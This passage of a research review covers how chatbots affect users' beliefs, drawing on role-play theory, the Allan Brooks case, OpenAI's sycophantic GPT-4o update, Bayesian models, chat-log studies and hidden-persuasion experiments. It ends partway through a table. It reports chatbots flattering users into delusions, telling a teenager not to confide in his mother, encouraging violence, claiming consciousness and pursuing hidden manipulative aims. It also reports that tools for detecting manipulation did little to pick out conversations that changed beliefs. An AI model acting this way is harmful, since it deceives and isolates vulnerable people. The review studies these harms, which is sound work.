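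*Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as a model that continues a text in which it plays a character. The operator's instructions work like the opening of a script that introduces a helpful assistant, and the user's messages supply the other character's lines. At each turn, the model generates what the assistant character would plausibly write next. On this account, a chatbot may write "I'm worried about you" because the line fits the character, whether or not the model can worry.

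Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a chatbot starts out as many possible characters, all compatible with the text so far, rather than one fixed character. Each new message rules some of them out. Their best-known illustration is the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot may say it has thought of one without having chosen anything. If the user asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object, and both objects may fit all its earlier answers. A current model that writes hidden notes could record its choice there.

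The user's messages help determine which character the model plays. Asking a chatbot for its opinion of spreadsheets gets an office assistant, while asking whether it fears death makes a very different character more likely. The training text includes a lot of science fiction, which gives the model many examples of conversations with frightened or rebellious machines. On this account, there is no hidden actor with its own plans behind the characters. A person may still act on what a character writes, which can have real consequences.

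The role-play account describes chatbots but does not predict how persuasive any of them is. Post-training has also made the assistant character more stable since 2023. The account is most useful for long conversations, where the accumulated dialogue can outweigh the operator's short introduction.

### Affirmative narration

Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, apply such ideas to conversations that disturbed or harmed people. They read transcripts as literary scholars read novels, and they call the pattern they found affirmative narration. Actors in improvised theatre follow a rule called "yes, and", accepting what a partner offers and adding to it, but they also create tension by giving their characters conflicting aims. Roine and colleagues find that chatbots instead keep validating the user, which they call "yes, and yes".

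The process begins when the user treats the chatbot as a reliable character. In February 2023, the journalist Kevin Roose talked for two hours with the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. He asked who had trained it, and it named Alice, Bob and Carol, names often used in textbook examples. He asked for their surnames, and it gave them, along with a short story about each person. When he asked whether the names were real, it replied that its trainers were hiding their identities from it.

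Each of these questions assumed that the chatbot had a past it could report, so the most likely continuation was a character with a past. Roose later told the chatbot that he trusted and liked it, and it wrote that it loved him. His attempts to change the subject failed until he asked for help buying a rake. It then returned to the plain style of a search assistant, as one would expect from the role-play account. Most users never see such an abrupt switch. They see confident prose and tidy numbered lists, which make the character seem trustworthy, according to Roine and colleagues.

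Masterplots, which are story patterns familiar across a culture, give a character something to do. One example is the story of the lone inventor whom experts ignore. Masterplots are regular enough for a very simple program to use. According to Liu, Joshi and Dawson, the linguist Joseph Grimes wrote software around 1960 that generated fairy tales by choosing and ordering events from a list of 31 standard plot events. In a conversation, a masterplot gives both parties a role and suggests what should happen next. If the user is the lone inventor, for example, the chatbot can be the loyal assistant, and the plot then calls for a breakthrough followed by doubters.

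The same roles can isolate the user. If the user is a misunderstood genius and only the chatbot sees it, family and friends are cast as people who don't understand. The starkest examples come from lawsuits against OpenAI over the suicides of people who had confided in ChatGPT. In a conversation quoted in one complaint, a 16-year-old wrote that he wanted to tell his mother about his pain, and ChatGPT replied that for now it was wise not to. Roine and colleagues don't claim that ChatGPT caused these deaths, and they note that lawyers picked the excerpts to support their case.

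### Allan Brooks and "Lawrence"

Their most detailed example of changing masterplots is Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Canada who had used ChatGPT for years as a better search engine. Over three weeks in May 2025, he came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics, called Chronoarithmics. He named the chatbot Lawrence because it reminded him of a British butler, and he compared it to J.A.R.V.I.S., the AI assistant in the *Iron Man* films.

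Brooks had doubts and raised them repeatedly. Each time, ChatGPT's answer moved the story on:

| What Brooks raised | What ChatGPT replied | Familiar plot |
|---|---|---|
| He had not finished high school | Figures such as Leonardo da Vinci show that formal education can hold people back | The lone inventor |
| He wanted proof that the ideas had real uses | Simulations showed that the method could break standard encryption, and he had to warn people | The techno-thriller |
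| Security agencies and companies did not respond to his warnings | At least one national security agency was probably watching him | The conspiracy |

Each doubt was a good reason to stop believing, but within these plots it became a reason to continue. Lacking a diploma hurts a job applicant, but the lone inventor in a story almost has to lack one. Silence from the experts would normally suggest that the discovery was worthless, but in a conspiracy story it suggests that someone powerful is hiding the truth. Once Brooks had accepted that plot, very little could have counted against it.

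The plots in Brooks's conversations with the chatbot never reached an ending. In an ordinary story, the hero wins or loses, and the teller then explains what the events meant. Roine and colleagues argue that this last step gives people some distance from the events, and that Brooks never reached it because there was always another task. Because his role was that of a lone hero with the chatbot as his only helper, it also became his main companion.

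Brooks finally described the discovery to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which he used at work. It told him he had seen a demonstration of how well language models generate convincing but false stories. When he confronted ChatGPT, it agreed that much of what they had built was simulated. Gemini did not have the three weeks of earlier conversation in which Brooks was a genius and ChatGPT was his butler, so the role-play account would predict a more sober answer from it. But Gemini was also a different model, so the case doesn't show whether its answer was more sober because of the fresh start or the different training.

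### What close reading can establish

The Brooks case shows how a chatbot can keep a false belief going for weeks when the user keeps questioning it, but not how often this happens. Roine and colleagues chose conversations that had ended badly enough to reach the news or the courts. Someone who told a chatbot about a supposed mathematical breakthrough and learned that the idea was wrong would not appear in their collection. Brooks now campaigns for the responsible use of language models, and Roine and colleagues acknowledge that he probably selected the passages he made public. To estimate how common the pattern is, researchers would have to sample ordinary conversations.

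Close reading is also weak evidence about causes. Roine and colleagues argue that chatbots use masterplots to keep people talking because companies have tried to maximise engagement. The transcripts fit that explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that the model is just continuing the text. In the stories a model learned from, a hero's moment of doubt usually comes before reassurance and a new challenge, so the model would produce the same replies without any pressure to hold the user's attention. Training that rewards agreeable answers would make such replies more likely. To separate these explanations, developers would have to compare models with the same general training but different post-training.

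Roine and colleagues also argue that chatbots are riskier than novels or games because nothing marks where the fiction starts and stops. A novel has a cover, and live role-players hold a debriefing afterwards to keep their characters' feelings out of their own lives. Green and Brock's results suggest that a label alone would not be enough, because their students' beliefs moved about as far when the story was labelled as fiction. But a belief about violence in shopping centres is easier to pick up than the belief that one has discovered a new mathematics, and a clear label might do more against the second kind. Debriefing has an advantage over a label because other people take part in it, but nobody else has read a chatbot user's private conversation.

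### Conversations about consciousness and the cosmos

Some people talk with chatbots about questions that no experiment can settle, such as whether the universe has a purpose. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) examines two long conversations of this kind. With suitable prompting, the model discussed its own possible consciousness and the place of artificial intelligence in the fate of the cosmos. Shanahan and Singler traced its images and ideas to likely sources, both ancient and modern, including myths and esoteric traditions, and connected these to online communities that use similar language today.

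A model can sound profound because it recombines material that people have found profound for centuries. The conversation can still have value, since priests and poets also draw on a tradition. But the user can't see where the ideas come from, and may mistake an old idea for something the machine has discovered about itself. A chatbot that hints it is awakening is continuing one of the most familiar plots about artificial intelligence, and a user who replies with wonder makes the next hint more likely.

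Shanahan and Singler set out to explore what a model would produce, and they knew how it worked. Someone who is grieving or lonely might respond to the same text very differently. Two conversations steered by a researcher also can't show how often chatbots bring up such themes unprompted. Persuasion experiments are of little help either, because they measure movement towards a position chosen in advance. These conversations may have no such position, and they may change a person's sense of what her life is for without changing her opinions.

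### A co-author for a life story

Philosophers and psychologists have long argued that people understand themselves partly through the story they tell about their lives. Marya Schechtman developed an influential version of this view in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996). She argues that a person must be able to explain at least parts of their self-narrative, and that it must fit the basic facts other people can observe. Galen Strawson objected in *Against Narrativity* (2004) that many people, himself included, live perfectly well without experiencing their lives as a story. If he is right, chatbots can influence some people's self-narratives a great deal and others' hardly at all.

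Other people help shape such a story. Suppose a man loses his job and tells a friend that his manager was jealous of him. The friend may sympathise and then remind him that he missed three deadlines. A chatbot has no information about the deadlines unless he mentions them. It can write a moving and coherent account in which a jealous manager pushes out a talented man, and this may satisfy Schechtman's first condition but fail the second.

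In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), the philosopher Lucy Osler argues that because people use chatbots to think, remember and describe their lives, errors can develop in the exchange between the two. The usual worry, that chatbots produce false statements, covers only part of this problem. The chatbot may introduce a mistake, or it may accept and elaborate one that the user brought. Her main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot that he was an assassin and received an admiring reply. In 2021, he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Chail already had the idea of being an assassin, and the chatbot treated the role as real when another person might have questioned it.

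Building on a person's account can also help them. Putting a painful event into words can make it easier to think about, and a chatbot can suggest interpretations the person hasn't considered. The man who lost his job might be convinced at first that he fails at everything. A question from the chatbot about earlier setbacks may remind him of two that he recovered from. Therapists use a similar technique, called cognitive restructuring, in which people examine a negative thought and look for a more accurate one.

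Sharma, Rushton and colleagues (2024) built a tool that uses a language model to guide people through this technique, and studied it with 15,531 visitors to a mental health website. Straight after the exercise, about two-thirds of participants reported that their negative emotions had become less intense. These self-reports don't show how many would have felt better anyway or how long the relief lasted. In the *Future You* experiment, people also felt closer to their later selves after talking with a chatbot that played that later self. The Reddit study is a reason for caution, because reflection in the chat did not carry over into users' later comments.

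Cognitive restructuring also differs from affirmative narration in that the person compares a thought with the evidence and may have to give it up. In the Brooks conversations, ChatGPT instead reinterpreted the evidence to preserve the thought. Both approaches can leave people feeling better at the end of a session, so a developer who looks only at user satisfaction could easily mistake one for the other.

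## Agreement that strengthens a belief over long conversations

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users regardless of the merits of what they say. It can strengthen a belief without adding any new argument, because people take agreement itself as a sign that they are right. Allan Brooks brought his own idea to ChatGPT, which agreed with him for three weeks, and he became more and more certain. Nobody had instructed the model to convince him of anything, whereas in a persuasion experiment the researchers choose a position and the model argues for it.

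### Where the agreement comes from

Post-training makes models agreeable partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some scores come from people's reactions, or from a second model trained to predict those reactions, and these scores tend to be higher for replies that take the user's side.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their view of reality. The researchers also found that a scoring model Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes gave a higher score to the riskier reply.

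The conversation so far also makes the model more likely to agree. After ten replies that praise a theory, more praise is a more natural continuation than a retraction. If the user then asks "Are you sure?", the earlier replies influence the answer. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Geng and others in which models answered questions such as a moral dilemma quite differently after ten rounds of discussion.

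Stored memories can carry the effect into the next conversation. If the software has saved a note that the user is developing a new theory of gravity, a new chat starts with that note in the input. Some users do the same by hand. In one of the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, a user asked for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into one new conversation after another.

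### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores used in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

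OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to reduce the sycophancy, and began restoring the old version on Monday. It also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so generally.

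In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up records how someone felt about one reply, so it can't show that a hundred replies they liked left them with a false belief.

This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and outsiders can't check how much each change contributed. Withdrawing the update didn't remove the problem, since Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT came in May, after OpenAI had restored the old version.

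### From 5 percent to 81 percent in four agreements

A short calculation shows how agreement can mislead someone who is thinking quite carefully. Suppose an amateur mathematician believes there is a 5 percent chance that his proof of a famous conjecture is correct. He shows it to a chatbot, which says that it works. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, tells him what to do with that answer:

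new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if the proof is right ÷ chance of agreement if it is wrong)

A user assumes that the chatbot is three times as likely to approve a correct proof as a wrong one, so each time it agrees, he triples his odds that his proof is correct.

| Agreements so far | Odds that the proof is right | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5 percent |
| 1 | 3 to 19 | 14 percent |
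| 2 | 9 to 19 | 32 percent |
| 3 | 27 to 19 | 59 percent |
| 4 | 81 to 19 | 81 percent |

Tripling his odds after each agreement would be reasonable if the opinion came from an expert who approves 90 percent of correct proofs and 30 percent of wrong ones. If the chatbot approves 90 percent of both, the multiplier is one, so he should still be at 5 percent after four agreements, not 81 percent.

Real models fall in between. Suppose the chatbot agrees automatically 60 percent of the time and otherwise judges as well as the expert. It then approves 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 96 percent of correct proofs and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 72 percent of wrong ones. The ratio is 1.33, so four agreements should raise his belief to only 14 percent.

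He may also be counting the same evidence several times. Multiplying by three at each step is right only if each agreement is a separate judgement, as it would be if he had asked four experts who had never met. In a single conversation, the later agreements partly follow from the first. If they follow from it entirely, the four agreements count as only one, even with an honest chatbot, and he should again stop at 14 percent.

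A user should still take a rare objection from the partly sycophantic chatbot as seriously as one from the expert. The chatbot objects to 4 percent of correct proofs and 28 percent of wrong ones, the same one-to-seven ratio as the expert.

### A simulated user who reasons correctly

In this calculation, the user's growing confidence doesn't affect what the chatbot writes. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a formal model that includes this feedback. A simulated user is unsure which of two claims is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts at 50 percent. Each round has four steps:

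1. The user states one of the two views at random, in proportion to her belief. If she is 70 percent confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70 percent of the time.
2. The chatbot finds two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. If the reply is impartial, it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. If the reply is sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the view she just stated, and invents evidence if necessary.
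4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule.

Each report multiplies or divides her odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, so she becomes 99 percent sure of the false claim once she has received 12 more reports for it than against it. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how many reached that point.

Almost no users became certain of a false view when the chatbot was impartial. When it was always sycophantic, half did, because each user became certain of whichever view she stated first. The rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot even when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic. As a rough guide to real chatbots, Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that 50 to 70 percent of leading models' replies are sycophantic.

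Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence reduced the problem but did not remove it, because a chatbot can still mislead by choosing which true facts to mention. In the model, if vaccines are safe, a randomly chosen piece of evidence suggests danger 40 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of two pieces suggests danger is 1 − 0.6² = 64 percent, and a sycophantic chatbot will pick that piece for a user who has just said she is worried. If all its replies are sycophantic, the true facts she hears will support her belief in the danger more often than not once that belief passes about 71 percent.

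This first user follows the rule correctly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial, as the amateur mathematician did. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is from its replies. She became sure of the false claim much less often than the first user. When more than about half of the replies were sycophantic, she tended to notice and stopped relying on them. When fewer were, she still became sure of the false claim more often than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that only selected true facts misled her more than one that made facts up, probably because selection is harder to notice.

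The paper's title makes this sound worse than it is for the informed user. If her expectations about chatbots are right on average, the laws of probability cap her overall chance of ever becoming 99 percent sure of the false claim at 1 in 99. Sycophancy increases a risk that is still small for her, though Chandra and colleagues point out that a small risk affects many people when hundreds of millions use a product.

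The simulated user also can't ask a friend or look anything up, so the model probably fits someone who has withdrawn from other people better than it fits an ordinary user. On the other hand, real people don't always become sceptical when they notice flattery. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some participants discounted a flattering chatbot and others welcomed it. Brooks came to suspect that ChatGPT was just agreeing with him, but carried on for some time anyway.

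### Experiments on people in the wrong

The best evidence that sycophancy changes real people's judgement comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, and found that the models did so 49 percent more often than people did, on average. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

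The models also replied to statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Of the replies that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected the act, 47 percent endorsed it. For a typical model, only about 1,400 of its 6,560 replies were that clear, so the share of all replies that endorsed harm was much lower.

The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a conflict from the forum and read one reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions. In the third, they recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower people rated themselves, on seven-point scales, after affirming replies than after critical ones.

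| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received affirmation. This may be partly because the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

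Participants rated the affirming replies as better, trusted the model more, and were about 13 percent more willing to return to it with a similar question. Neither a neutral tone nor the AI label reduced the effect on their judgement, although people trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI. The effect was larger among people who saw the adviser as objective.

Nobody received a neutral reply, so the design can't separate the effect of affirmation from that of criticism. Some of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but participants often read them as mild approval. In the live chats, nobody else had judged the conflict, so some participants may have been in the right. The experiments also stopped at eight turns and didn't measure whether anyone apologised in real life.

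The effect appeared across a broad sample, and differences in personality or attitudes to AI explained little of it. This shows that the effect isn't limited to people who are already unwell.

### Nineteen people's conversations

Researchers can't ethically encourage someone's false belief for months, so the evidence on long conversations comes from records of real ones. Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or from their families. Many came from a support group, the Human Line Project. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers drew up 28 categories, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings, and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to sort the messages. On a test sample, the model's labels matched the majority view of three human readers 78 percent of the time.

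About half of the logs involved supposed scientific discoveries, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved the idea that the AI was conscious. In some, people wrote that they had supernatural powers or that someone was watching them. The researchers classed 15.5 percent of users' messages as showing delusional thinking.

The chatbots encouraged much of this. In 37.5 percent of their messages, they described the user or the user's ideas as very important. One told a user that their thought was the kind of thing that becomes "multi-billion-dollar IP". In 21.2 percent of messages, the chatbots implied that they were conscious or had feelings. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to suggest that it was conscious.

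The paper gives the share of sycophantic chatbot messages as over 70 percent in one place and over 80 percent in another. Both figures overstate how much flattery there was, because the category includes summarising what the user has just said, which good listeners also do. These summaries made up 36.3 percent of chatbot messages.

Conversations tended to continue more than twice as long after a romantic message as they otherwise did. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking, but they acknowledge that deep involvement could instead lead people to write both more messages and more affectionate ones.

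The researchers also checked by hand every message in which Gemini had detected thoughts of suicide or violence. They confirmed that 69 were about suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9 percent. After 82 messages about violence towards others, the chatbots discouraged violence only 16.7 percent of the time. The paper again gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 17 percent and 33.3 percent. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, then take revenge if he still wanted to.

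These logs show what can happen in a conversation that goes badly wrong, but not which features distinguish it from a harmless one, because the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. Someone who enjoys a long romantic role-play with a chatbot and suffers no harm might receive just as many declarations of love.

### A million and a half conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues started instead with ordinary use. They had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations themselves.

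Researchers looked for "reality distortion potential", which they rated as severe when, for example, the chatbot confirmed a delusional belief or made up information. Severe cases occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In 0.048 percent, or about 1 in 2,100, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as ending a relationship because of it. Most of these users still held the belief when the conversation ended.

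The most common cause was agreement. Claude often confirmed what the user already suspected, with words such as "CONFIRMED" or "SMOKING GUN", but seldom invented facts. Some users treated glitches and coincidences as proof that relatives or intelligence services were following them, and took each confirmation as further evidence. In most conversations with this kind of risk, the distortion grew over time. Users seldom tested their beliefs against other evidence. This pattern is close to the loop that Chandra and colleagues simulated.

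Because these events are so rare, small classification errors can distort the measured rate. If the software wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05 percent. The researchers report that over 95 percent of the software's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but that test is too loose to rule out such errors. The rate could also be too low, because the study examined each conversation in isolation and missed beliefs that grew over many chats and consequences that users never mentioned.

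The rates are also per conversation, not per person. The 19 people in the other study had about 250 conversations each. If a typical user had 250 conversations a year and the risk were the same in each, a rate of 0.076 percent would mean that about 17 percent of users had at least one severe case a year. If the cases were concentrated among a few heavy users, the share would be far smaller. The study can't show which is closer to the truth.

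The share of user-rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of some kind rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. People may have changed how they use Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Neither study shows whether newer models do better in long conversations. About 60 percent of the conversations with Claude used Sonnet 4.5, a fairly recent model at the time, but the study did not compare models. In the logs from the 19 users, 81 percent of chats were with GPT-4o and 11.8 percent with its successor, GPT-5. Moore and colleagues also found sycophancy and delusional content with GPT-5, but had too little data to tell whether there was less of it. A fair test would be to continue the same long conversations with an old and a new model, because a model that responds sensibly to a strange claim in its first reply may still agree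 with it after 200 replies.

### Patients and lawsuits

Clinical reports are fewer and less detailed. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes by Olsen and others, which found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have been harmful, and a report by Pierre and others on a single patient. Neither analysed the conversations. Psychiatrists can note chatbot use only if the patient brings it up or they ask about it, so their notes could miss many cases. The notes also record what patients and doctors suspected, which may be wrong.

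Chandra and colleagues recount press reports about Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. He reportedly had no history of mental illness. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut off his family. By late 2025, the Human Line Project had collected almost 300 reports of people who became convinced of outlandish ideas after long exchanges with chatbots, and journalists had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

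In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. According to the complaint about Joe Ceccanti, who died at 48, ChatGPT led him to believe that it was a conscious being called SEL that could control the world if he freed it. The complaint about Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, quotes ChatGPT telling him that he did not owe his parents a reply to their messages. Roine and colleagues report that by April 2026, people had also sued Google and the role-play app Character.AI.

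If these allegations go to trial, the full logs could become evidence, and a court could examine what the company knew. But a ruling on whether the company is responsible for one person's harm would not show how often such harm occurs.

### Cause, trigger or symptom

Newspapers call these cases "AI psychosis", which is not a medical diagnosis. Psychosis usually involves other symptoms besides false beliefs, such as hallucinations or disorganised speech, and public accounts of these cases often describe only the beliefs. Moore and colleagues therefore prefer "AI delusions". That term may not always fit either, because the American diagnostic manual defines delusions as beliefs that don't change in the face of conflicting evidence, and some of the people in these reports gave up their beliefs when they saw such evidence.

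The main dispute is about the chatbot's role in delusions. It might cause a delusion in someone who would otherwise never have had one, or it might bring on or worsen an episode in someone already at risk. Heavy chatbot use might instead be a symptom, because a person who is becoming unwell may stay up all night writing about a discovery, whether to a chatbot or in a notebook.

The symptom view has historical support. People have long built new technology into their delusions, and a paper from 1919 describes patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. Unlike a notebook, however, a chatbot can tell a user that a supposed discovery is real. Moore and colleagues cite psychological theories in which an unusual idea is more likely to become a delusion when other people validate it instead of questioning it. If those theories are right, a sycophantic chatbot could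 at least trigger a delusion.

The claim that chatbots cause delusions in healthy people has the weakest support. Reports often stress that someone had no history of mental illness, but nobody has such a history before a first episode. Timing is also weak evidence because so many people use chatbots. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. Suppose 20 in 100,000 adults have a first episode of psychosis each year. Among 500 million users, that would be 100,000 people a year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would have used ChatGPT in the weeks before. A few hundred reports therefore can't show that chatbots cause psychosis. Most cases may go unreported, so the reports can't establish that chatbots are safe either.

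Separating the three explanations requires comparison groups. Researchers could compare the chat logs of people with a first episode of psychosis and similar people without one, using logs from before the patients' first symptoms. If chatbots contribute, the patients should have received more agreement with unusual ideas than people without psychosis who wrote about such ideas equally often. Researchers could use Moore and colleagues' categories for this if they also applied them to heavy users who came to no harm. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised data on harmful and borderline cases, which would make such a comparison much easier.

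Companies could also study the effects of their own updates. GPT-4o's sycophantic version was in use for only a few days, too short to affect psychiatric admissions measurably. But companies could give a less sycophantic model to a random half of users a few months before the rest. They could then count how many conversations in each half show a false belief growing, and check whether users in crisis turn to other people for help more often with the new model.

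## Influence outside the experiment: hidden persuasion, reach and attention

A company could learn whether a political slant in its chatbot changes users' opinions by giving different versions to random halves of them. Kalla (2026) ran a smaller test of this kind in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. It is the strongest evidence so far that persuasion experiments exaggerate how much chatbots persuade people in everyday use.

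### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

Kalla randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of those groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

The hidden arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points. On an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 27 points, they would be about 0.9 and 9.7 points. The open conversation therefore had about the same effect as a typical persuasive chat in an experiment, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion had less than a tenth of that effect.

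The smaller effect could easily be zero. If each group had about 1,050 people, and their first and last answers correlated at 0.8, the confidence interval would run from roughly −0.02 to 0.09. That interval would still exclude an effect a third as large as the open conversation's.

One likely reason is that the topic seldom arose. People ask chatbots about recipes, job applications and computer code, and many may go eight weeks without mentioning a particular economic policy. If the topic came up for 9 or 10 people in 100, and each of them moved by the full 0.36, the average would be about 0.034. The average would be about the same if it came up for everyone and each person moved a tenth as far. In the first case, hidden persuasion is as strong as open persuasion when the topic comes up, while in the second it is weak. Comparing only the people in each group who raised the topic would help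 distinguish the two cases, because the chatbots should have behaved alike until then.

Hidden arguments may also have less effect because they are mixed in with other material. Someone who asks how a tariff affects the price of a washing machine wants a figure, and may skim a counterargument in the third paragraph. A chatbot that has to hide its aim also can't spend ten minutes discussing the policy. The effect of any arguments from the early weeks had time to fade, while the open conversation came at the end.

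A wish to please the researcher may explain some of the gap too, since only the open conversation made its purpose obvious.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. Eight months earlier, Chen and colleagues, including Kalla, had warned in a benchmark paper that people who gain control of widely used chatbots could run mass persuasion campaigns. The field experiment comes close to testing that scenario, and it suggests that a chatbot is fairly ineffective if it waits for the user to raise the topic.

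However, the experiment covers only one policy and one direction of argument. An operator with a political aim could have the chatbot bring up the topic itself, or slant its answers on dozens of topics at once. The operator could also use it to reinforce the views of people who already lean the operator's way, which research on sycophancy suggests is easier than changing people's views. The experiment also doesn't show how a slanted chatbot affects people who ask about something on which they have no opinion yet.

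### Advisers with a concealed aim

Concealed aims seem to matter more when they concern what a person has asked about. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain choose an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and discuss it with GPT-4o for at least five turns. For some participants, GPT-4o had a hidden harmful aim, such as serving a company's commercial interests. For others, it had a hidden aim meant to benefit the user, and for a control group it had no hidden aim.

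Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. For the investment question, the belief was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. People whose adviser had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief (odds ratio 2.01).

Ratings changed by 15.7 points on average, but this figure ignores the direction of the change and includes the control group, so it doesn't measure the effect of a hidden aim. If the comparison group for the odds ratio includes people whose adviser had a beneficial aim, some of the gap may come from those advisers pushing the other way. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs only right after the conversation.

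The researchers then tested whether software could spot the conversations that had changed people's beliefs. They applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or deception, along with a rating of overall persuasiveness. Only the persuasiveness rating correlated significantly with how far beliefs moved, and the correlation was just 0.14. A company that scans conversations for manipulative wording would therefore learn little about how much those conversations change users' beliefs.

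Language models that read the transcript and predicted the final rating did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. But their predictions were off by 14 to 17 points on average. Assuming that nobody would change gives an average error of 15.7 points, so the models would be of little use for judging individual conversations.

Unlike Kalla's participants, everyone in this experiment discussed the relevant topic, and nobody could leave after a single reply. The advisers could also use manipulative tactics. These conditions favour influence, but they apply to some real situations, such as when a person asks a chatbot for financial advice and keeps asking follow-up questions.

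### Slanted answers without an order to persuade

A chatbot can have a political slant without being instructed to change minds. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them which. Participants used it to learn about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a marriage that is harder to end by divorce.

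Opinions often moved towards the model's slant, even when that slant opposed the participant's party. Democrats who used the conservative model became more favourable to conservative positions than Democrats who used the neutral one. Most participants treated the chatbot like a search engine. About 81 percent began by asking what the topic was, and only about 6 percent asked for the model's opinion.

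The neutral model also moved members of both parties in a liberal direction on topics that liberals usually support, and the liberal model moved them no further. An unfamiliar idea may sound appealing as soon as someone explains it, so even a balanced description can change opinions.

In another task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and revised it. The table shows the average change in each service's share, in percentage points, when the model's slant opposed the participant's party.

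| Participants and model | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
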